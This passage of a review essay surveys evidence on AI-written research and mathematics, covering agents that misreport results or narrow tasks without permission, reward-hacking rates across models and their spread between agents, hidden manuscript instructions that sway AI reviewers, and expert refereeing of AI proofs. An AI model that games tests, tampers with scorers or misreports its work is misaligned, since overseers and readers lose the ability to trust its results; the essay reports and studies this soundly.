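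The agents also judged their own work leniently and narrowed the task without permission, much as the provers did when they proved a special case. However, the check was strict, since one failed item failed the whole paper.

On closer inspection, the failures look less like deliberate fabrication. *RIDAR* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of misreporting by research agents, including fabrication, where no record of the claimed work exists, reporting manipulation, where the records contradict the description, and contribution inflation, where a paper overstates a result or hides an important limitation. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' test and found 53 results without proper support. In 47 of these, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.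 For example, a paper might report a standard deviation as an average, or give the old method's score as the new method's.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also went through the original verdicts item by item. Papers failed 52% of the items on whether the code matched the description, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In one typical failure, a paper claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. This looks more like carelessness than deliberate deception, but it still misleads readers who rely on the number.

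The pass rates also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers in the original test, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of them again, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the cleanest, so the ranking did not come only from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's models.

### AI reviewers as a target

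If AI models write papers in large numbers, other models will probably review many of them, and those reviews could become a reward signal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the ratings of AI-written papers and marked papers down for critical statements or warnings about risks. Training on such reviews would reward a model for leaving out its doubts. In mathematics, the model might stop making the apologetic remarks that Tao values because they show readers where the difficulty lies.

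An AI reviewer also has too little information if it reads only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect the faults they had studied, using sets of projects in which half had the fault. When the model read only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also had the code and the logs of every run, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the faults by hand, and naturally occurring faults may be harder or easier to find.

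*BadScientist* (2025) pits an agent that writes convincing but unsound papers against AI reviewers. It also cites evidence that instructions hidden in a manuscript can sway an AI reviewer's verdict. In the simulated publishing system of *LLM-REVal* (2025), the research agent predicts the results of its experiments instead of running them in full, and the reviewers can reward only what is written in the paper.

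A mathematical proof is easier to review this way, because all the evidence is in the text. But a reviewer without the original question would not notice if the problem had been altered.

### How often agents cheat, and how it spreads

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it gives the most current comparison between models. Its test runs 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

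| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is 4.1%, for example, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of current training. But the models differ in many ways besides training, so the table doesn't show which part of the training matters. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

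A model's rate of reward hacking can also change greatly with its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

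Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence telling the teams that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

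After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing that code. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably play a part. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, which would explain why cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A teammate's code also gives agents a method that works, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

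The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. On a second problem in the same conversation, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

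Agents that share a library of AI-written proofs might copy a faulty formal statement in the same way, since they would treat its acceptance into the library as evidence that it was correct. But Vaid studied only programming problems with one bad test.

### Gaming, error and ambiguous instructions

A rate of cheating can include cases where a model learned to exploit the score, made an ordinary mistake, or misunderstood what the instructions allowed.

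To test whether models cheat because they misunderstand the rules, researchers can make the rules explicit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Since some cheating remained, misunderstanding can explain at most part of the original rate. It may not explain the whole drop either, because a strict warning can also deter a model that already knew the rules.

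Asking a model about its own cheating is less useful. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and the institute thinks some may really have misunderstood what was allowed.

An experiment can separate gaming from error by changing what scores well and leaving everything else alone. Luo and colleagues did this when they reversed which measure looked better. Agent Laboratory's choice did not follow the better-looking measure, which suggests error. When they swapped the test results, both systems' choices moved towards the higher scores, as expected if the systems were gaming. The same approach could extend Alfaqeeh and colleagues' work. If the misplaced numbers made the agent's method look better much more often than worse, carelessness alone would be a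 poor explanation.

This comparison is harder with altered theorems. A model that misread problems at random would make some easier and some harder, but it would finish more proofs of the easier ones. Its finished proofs would then look like evidence of gaming even if there had been none, so researchers would also have to examine its failed attempts.

Another design places a known shortcut in the task and records whether the agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) adapted a set of computer tasks this way in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, so that a program can detect the gaming without a human or AI judge. A mathematical version could give a model a deliberately flawed formal statement and a clear description in words of the intended one. The model could prove the flawed version, repair it or report the problem. If the instructions asked it to report flaws, proving the flawed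 version without comment would violate them, although the model might not have noticed the flaw.

None of these studies shows that a reward taught the behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training, preferably with a second version trained on a corrected reward. Tan's experiment comes closest, since the gaming became apparent as training raised the reward. Vaid's agents had the same parameters in every condition, so the large differences between conditions came from what the agents read, although earlier training may have made them susceptible to it.

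### How far these tasks resemble mathematics

Several of the faults in AI-written papers have no close equivalent in proofs. If a system runs 200 experiments and reports only the best one, it misleads readers, because the best result is partly luck. A correct proof still establishes its theorem even if the system needed 200 attempts to find it. Mathematical papers also have no dataset to invent or test score to inflate, unless they rely on numerical experiments.

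An agent cannot change the problem when people write the formal statement and Lean checks the proof, but it can when it writes the statement itself, chooses which version of a problem to attempt, or describes its result in words. The cases closest to mathematics are therefore those in which agents narrowed the task or claimed more than they had done.

Almost all these tests check whether the agent's work was honest and correct, so an agent could pass them without offering any insight. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes one exception, in which agents rediscovered known results in simulated physics. Some reached the correct answer but defended a wrong explanation of the mechanism. A model could similarly prove the two-squares rule correctly and then claim that it holds only because i² = −1. The version with a² + 2b² shows that this explanation is wrong, but Lean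 would still accept the proof.

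## Expert judgements of AI-written proofs

A mathematician who referees a proof can assess qualities that Lean cannot check, such as whether the argument shows why the theorem holds. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has collected many such judgements. It gives AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, so they cannot look up the answers.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger works. They had a proof of each, about five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. They treated this round as an experiment and did not formally grade the entries.

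The organisers also tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got correct solutions to two of the ten. One of these, about speeding up a calculation with incomplete data, was better than the solution Tammy Kolda, who set the question, had written. She wrote that it contained an insight she had not yet seen, though it was obvious in hindsight. She then searched for the main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

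Several failed attempts answered an easier question than the one asked, as also happened in An and colleagues' experiments. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, with rules that do not use the polynomials defining that distribution. The best attempts used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any distribution because it builds the distribution's formula into the rules. Williams had excluded such rules, and called the answer trivial.

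AI companies did better than outside groups using public models, which added only one problem to the organisers' two. OpenAI's models appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that mathematicians had given OpenAI's models feedback during the week. Google said its run involved no human intervention.

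Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, was impressed by the solved problems but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the correct solutions he had seen had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics.

### Thirty-nine proofs and thirty referees

The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten new problems from other mathematicians, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They dropped two candidates after preliminary tests, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that nearly settled it. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help.

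Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions at Harvard in June 2026, with two or three refereeing each solution. The possible grades were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and reject. An error counted as minor if the referee trusted any mathematician in the field to fix it without another review. The table counts the editors' final decisions.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
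|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | The same model with one prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil returned no solution to one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults disrupted Momus's run. ProofCouncil and Moonshot run GPT-5.5 Pro within software that makes it check and revise its work. ProofCouncil produced six passing solutions at 27 times the cost of ChatGPT alone, and Moonshot produced five at 41 times the cost. ChatGPT alone also produced five.

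These grades are a poor measure of exposition because the organisers told referees to give every comprehensible and correct proof a grade of at least minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. The pass rate therefore measures roughly what a reward for correctness would, and the evidence about insight is in the referees' comments.

### What the referees complained about

Referees repeatedly complained that the proofs explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed the hardest ones. ChatGPT's attempt at a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence, was readable, but it spent a long time on easy material and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. Moonshot's solution to a combinatorics problem included a justification of the equation (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Its solution to a problem in computability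 theory was at times so pedantic that the referees lost track of the argument.

An and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests, and it hides the signs of difficulty that Tao wants readers to see. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer says that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way" and that convincing yourself a proof is right takes a lot of effort. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that Abouzaid called the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the main findings of the second round.

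The referees flagged missing or faulty references just as often, in at least 22 of the 39 solutions. Richard Schwartz had adapted one problem from his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by translating his published proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even copying the diagram labels, without citing it. The editors wrote that this would probably get a human submission rejected immediately, but the solution passed because its mathematics was sound. On another problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper that contains no such statement.

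Some comments were positive. The referees thought the exposition in one of ChatGPT's proofs was perhaps slightly above the human average. ProofCouncil used its own approach to solve a problem about random heat flow that had taken its three human authors four to five weeks. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and it proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution. They still wanted the importance of its central lemma explained in advance.

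### Correct proofs that leave out the idea

The editors rated two AI solutions to a problem about lattices essentially flawless, but referees had reservations about how well each explained the result. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who set the problem, had worked seriously on the underlying question for four to five months. ChatGPT solved the problem for $11. All the referees found its proof correct and complete, but one observed that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found Moonshot's proof routine to check but "not the most useful for providing conceptual organization and insight".

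In other cases a proof was correct but missed a connection. Suppose some non-negative weights add to 1, and we keep each one independently with probability p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which values of p the total we keep is at least p with probability at least p, for every choice of weights. With two weights of ½ and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if we keep both, which has probability 0.36, so p = 0.6 fails. Their main idea was to connect the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a non-negative sum. A known partial result on that conjecture settles the question for every p up to 10^−46.

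ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p = 1/k, and also when p = 2/k for k of at least 6, which appears to be new. Its central tool was the same conjecture in slightly different notation, but ProofCouncil did not identify it as such. All three referees recommended minor revisions. The proof adds to what mathematicians know about these probabilities, but a reader would not learn from it that the problem belongs to a theory almost 40 years old, or that a result in that theory covers a whole interval of values.

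One topology problem was to determine whether every space of a certain type is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both correctly answered no. ProofCouncil identified its counterexample as the surface of a ball, which makes it obvious why the space cannot shrink to a point. ChatGPT calculated its own counterexample's homology, an algebraic record of the holes in a space. One referee remarked that most topologists would choose to identify the sphere, which also gave a stronger result. Both solutions were "essentially flawless", so a reward based on these grades would not favour one over the other.

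Abouzaid described a similar choice after the first round. He had asked whether a certain kind of faceted surface in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed. The models smoothed the surface correctly near each corner but made mistakes when joining the pieces. He thought that long calculations with changes of coordinates could repair these proofs, but would become extremely burdensome in any more general setting. His own proof avoids most of that work, and experts can readily extend it to other spaces and higher dimensions. A repaired model proof would establish the same statement but would be much less useful to anyone trying to prove the next one.

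In *Daniel Litt* (2026), an interview with the investor Lisha Li, Litt likewise argues that current models can work through calculations and combine known techniques, but struggle with intuition, theory building and finding the right questions. He also wrote an essay that imagines a library where superintelligent AI has placed every possible proof. Mathematicians there could prove nothing new, but he thinks they would be delighted and get straight to work, because their job is to understand things. On this view, an abundance of correct proofs is welcome if people have the time and means to understand them.

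### The dispute over sphere packing

Formal proofs need separate treatment, because nobody expects to enjoy reading them and Lean has already checked that they are correct. Experts have argued instead about whether other people can build on the code and who deserves credit.

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres fills eight-dimensional space most densely, and she later won a Fields Medal for this work. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began a project in March 2024 to formalize the proof in Lean. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss, an AI model that the company Math, Inc. built for formalization, completed the final stages in February 2026. Gauss finished the eight-dimensional case in five days and the much larger 24-dimensional case in two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof.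 Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), Avigad writes that the team had a different kind of collaboration in mind and had not expected a company to use its computing power on their project for a splashy result. Matt Ballard called this a "drive-by proving". Avigad also points out that Gauss relied on almost two years of planning and creative work, mostly by early-career researchers. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had set aside part of the formalization for an undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. replied that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences.

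Nobody in this dispute doubted the theorem, which Viazovska's paper had already explained. The formalization could therefore add understanding mainly through well-chosen definitions and lemmas that others might reuse, and through what the participants learned by writing them. A finished proof can end the work before anyone gains those benefits. Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux and Viazovska, do however list project objectives that remain after the verification.

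The company clearly emphasises volume when it presents the result. In the abstract of the talk *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) announces that Gauss increased its code generation a thousandfold in a year and produced the largest single Lean proof in history. However, Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss rewrote the code it had written, cutting it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000, as a first step towards keeping it usable. The boast about size comes from the company's incentives and would make sense whatever reward was used to train Gauss.

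Gauss automatically cut the code from 500,000 lines to 200,000, so 60% of the original length was not needed to establish the results. If every accepted proof earned a reward of 1, a long version and a short one would score equally, and the original length is what we might expect from a process with no strong incentive for brevity. The automatic shortening suggests that excess length in a formal proof can be easy to remove. But reading the released version at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would still take about 14 weeks.

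The line counts alone do not show why the proof is shorter. The shorter version may omit duplicate passages, replace written-out steps with Lean's automated tactics, or use a better argument, and only the last would be new insight. Aryal's method of counting repeated text could measure how much of the reduction came from removing duplicates. Even a proof with no redundant lines could be impossible to learn from, like the two-squares calculation.

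Later use by other projects would be better evidence of insight in Gauss's code than the code's length. If other formalization projects start to build on its definitions and lemmas, those parts probably contain ideas worth reusing.

### Results that experts admired

The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at a distance of 1 but 16 at a distance of √65, because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those longer distances into units. In 1946, Paul Erdős used grids to get many unit distances and conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

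On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had used algebraic number theory to find a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Jacob Tsimerman found it really impressive, though he called the construction intimidating.

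Other mathematicians soon used the idea. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a short digest of the proof, with their reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Will Sawin (2026) followed with *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) then disproved a different conjecture with the help of related techniques, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. Roughly, that conjecture says that either adding the members of a set in pairs or multiplying them in pairs must produce many different numbers. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites Tao's own digest of the proof, written in July.

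This is strong evidence against the view that AI produces only opaque or minor results. By Avigad's standard, people understood the counterexample well enough to adapt it within weeks. But humans did much of the explaining, and the nine mathematicians who wrote the digested version included some of the best in the world. Few AI proofs will get that much attention. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific solver of Erdős problems, does similar work on a smaller scale. He told Quanta Magazine that his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

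Abouzaid and colleagues report smaller successes of the same kind from First Proof's second round. In the Möbius-band problem, ProofCouncil built its example from six triangles, which surprised the referees. They were also impressed by its notation once they had untangled it. Another problem was to find what certain coefficients in algebraic combinatorics count. Three systems found correct answers, all different from each other and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's answer was the nicest of the three and simpler than the human one, though a little more contrived.

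### Why the proofs cannot identify the cause

When a model spells out trivial steps and omits the main idea, the cause may be something other than the reward. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT all relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the same training lay behind most of their text, yet the referees judged their writing very differently. On the computability problem, they thought ChatGPT's exposition was the best of the four and found Moonshot's pedantic. On the topology problem, one referee ranked ChatGPT's solution among the two best written, while another thought Moonshot's was the worst. These differences must come from the surrounding software, the instructions or chance.

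The instructions alone could explain some of the pedantry. OpenAI's prompt for the second round asked the model to prove every intermediate statement completely or cite it carefully, and to structure the proof as careful lemmas and theorems. It did not ask for an explanation of the main idea. It also told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged the model to cover gaps with confident phrases. In Yang, Liu and Xu's tests, pressure to finish similarly led agents to hide fabricated data.

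People also decide what to release and when. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge publicized an AI-assisted proof, critics complained about the write-up. Quanta Magazine reported that he agreed and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Phillip Engel then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument. A reader who saw only the first version might have blamed the model's training for the unclear write-up, which was partly due to Alpöge's haste.

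Selection can also make AI proofs look better than they usually are. OpenAI chose to publish the unit-distance paper, so its quality shows what the company's model can do at its best. First Proof largely avoids this problem by fixing the problems in advance and publishing every solution. But its referees did not grade human proofs anonymously alongside the AI ones, and human papers also skip hard steps and omit motivation. Models may have learned both habits from such papers before reinforcement learning began.

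Isolating the effect of the reward would require training copies of one model with different rewards and having experts referee their proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. The referees would need to score explanation separately from correctness, or flawless proofs would again get the same grade whether or not they included the main idea. This would take many referees. First Proof needed thirty experts to referee 39 proofs, and comparing two rewards on ten problems, with four attempts at each, would produce 80.

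## AI companies' mass releases of mathematical results

Unlike the organisers of First Proof, AI companies can choose which of their models' proofs to publish and how much to disclose about failures. Their releases therefore reflect what the companies want to announce as well as what their models can do.

OpenAI released one result in May 2026, ten in August, and results on 372 problems in October. In May, the company privately asked several mathematicians, including Litt, Sawin and Gowers, to verify its unit-distance proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Such checks would be hard to arrange for hundreds of proofs at once.

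### Ten results and a dispute over credit

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had found results on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step, so a computer had checked all ten proofs in full.

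Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One improved the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the omission pointed to research misconduct.

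The other result was that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but found it less novel after studying it as he would a paper written by a human.

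The announcement had also exaggerated how little progress mathematicians had made. Willison (2026) quotes the original text, which claimed that all ten had seen "no progress on the main result" for ten years or more, a claim OpenAI later corrected. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and he blamed its "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

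Publicity explains the exaggerated announcement well, but the missing citations less well. Lean accepts a proof whether or not it credits anyone, so a reward based on Lean's acceptance would give a model no reason to look for earlier sources. But the people who prepared the manuscripts could have looked for them. Readers also lose some insight when a citation is missing, because the earlier papers show where an idea came from and how else it can be used.

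A more serious dispute followed in September, when OpenAI announced that it had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data, using their ideas and spending about $15 million on computing to finish first. OpenAI denied this. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour of someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort on the same problem. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

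### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, in 372 groups that each dealt with one open problem. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which is why some reports give 719. The often-quoted figure of 300 formalised results means that the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts were formalised, not that 300 of the 372 problems have a complete Lean proof.

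*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the results claimed in the manuscripts. The table combines the paper's percentages with the repository's totals.

| Quantity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a released result | 372 | 9% of attempts |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
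| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts with a formalised main result | 300 | 42% of 719 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate of 9% with the 45% that OpenAI had reported earlier. A success rate means little unless readers know how the company chose the problems.

The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total would be about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem with a result.

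Checking the manuscripts takes far more human effort than producing them did. First Proof needed 30 experts to referee 39 solutions, and at that rate the 719 manuscripts would need about 550 experts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told The Verge that mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for somebody else to read it, or wait for a Lean version (summarised in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026).

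Lean reduces that work only if the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Several mathematicians told The Verge that the two did not always match, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match across the release. The most famous result leaves little room for a mismatch, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the Riemann zeta function.

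The zeros of that function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude such zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip between real parts 0 and 1. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proves that none has real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is about 10^21, compared with roughly 10^12 if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

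According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought the result would have earned a human an immediate Fields Medal. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. But OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average cannot be used to estimate the resources it required.

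Other manuscripts depend on one another. A 62-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the release, neither confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The three withdrawals show the risk of this dependence. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

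By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found in the first four days. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of the results closest to theoretical computer science, quotes OpenAI's warning that unformalised results "could have issues".

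Experts complained more about the writing than about errors. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the manuscript he knew best made little sense on a quick reading. The Information Age article, written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The article also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol described one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". This is weaker evidence, because Kong and colleagues found that the related GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs.

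New AI results soon improved on two of the October theorems. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The October release also included a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that on 24 November OpenAI proved the minimum in the standard linear-circuit model is about n√(log n) steps. For a million data points, ignoring constant factors, this is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million.

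A mathematician who had spent those seven weeks on the October manuscripts would have studied theorems that were already out of date. The effort would still have been worthwhile if the proofs contained ideas that work on other problems. The manuscript on the zeta function, for example, introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers.

### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to do

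Before the release, OpenAI had announced that it had many results, without giving details. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI advises AI companies but has no power over their decisions.

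AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, but does not give the level of support for each one. The survey was open to anyone, so it may over-represent people with strong views.

Its proposals rest on three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody yet understands a result, the company must make sure that people come to understand it, including by funding the work needed. But mathematicians, not the companies, should direct that work.

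AGMAI asks mathematicians who fully understand a result to publish it and give talks in the usual way. The table compares its requests for results that no mathematician fully understands with what OpenAI did a week later.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
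| Use repositories that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Disclose the model's name, prompts, reasoning summaries, time and cost | Withheld the name, published ten reasoning summaries and gave an average computing time |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised the main results of 300 manuscripts and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many attempts failed | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems, but no full list |
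| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI published the prompts for the ten results with reasoning summaries, while Signal Desk says OpenAI published none. Either way, at least 362 of the 372 problems have no published prompt.

OpenAI defended its continued use of closed models by arguing that testing them on mathematics and other sciences helps it build better tools for those fields. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. AGMAI objects that researchers cannot use the system that produced the results, so a promise of future access only partly addresses this objection.

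AGMAI's request for readable papers is the most relevant to insight. AGMAI wants friendly introductions, precise statements and standard terminology, and says language models can easily make substantial improvements to a first draft. If so, some of the October manuscripts were hard to read because OpenAI had skipped or rushed an easy step. But AGMAI also wanted the results out as soon as possible, which left less time for rewriting.

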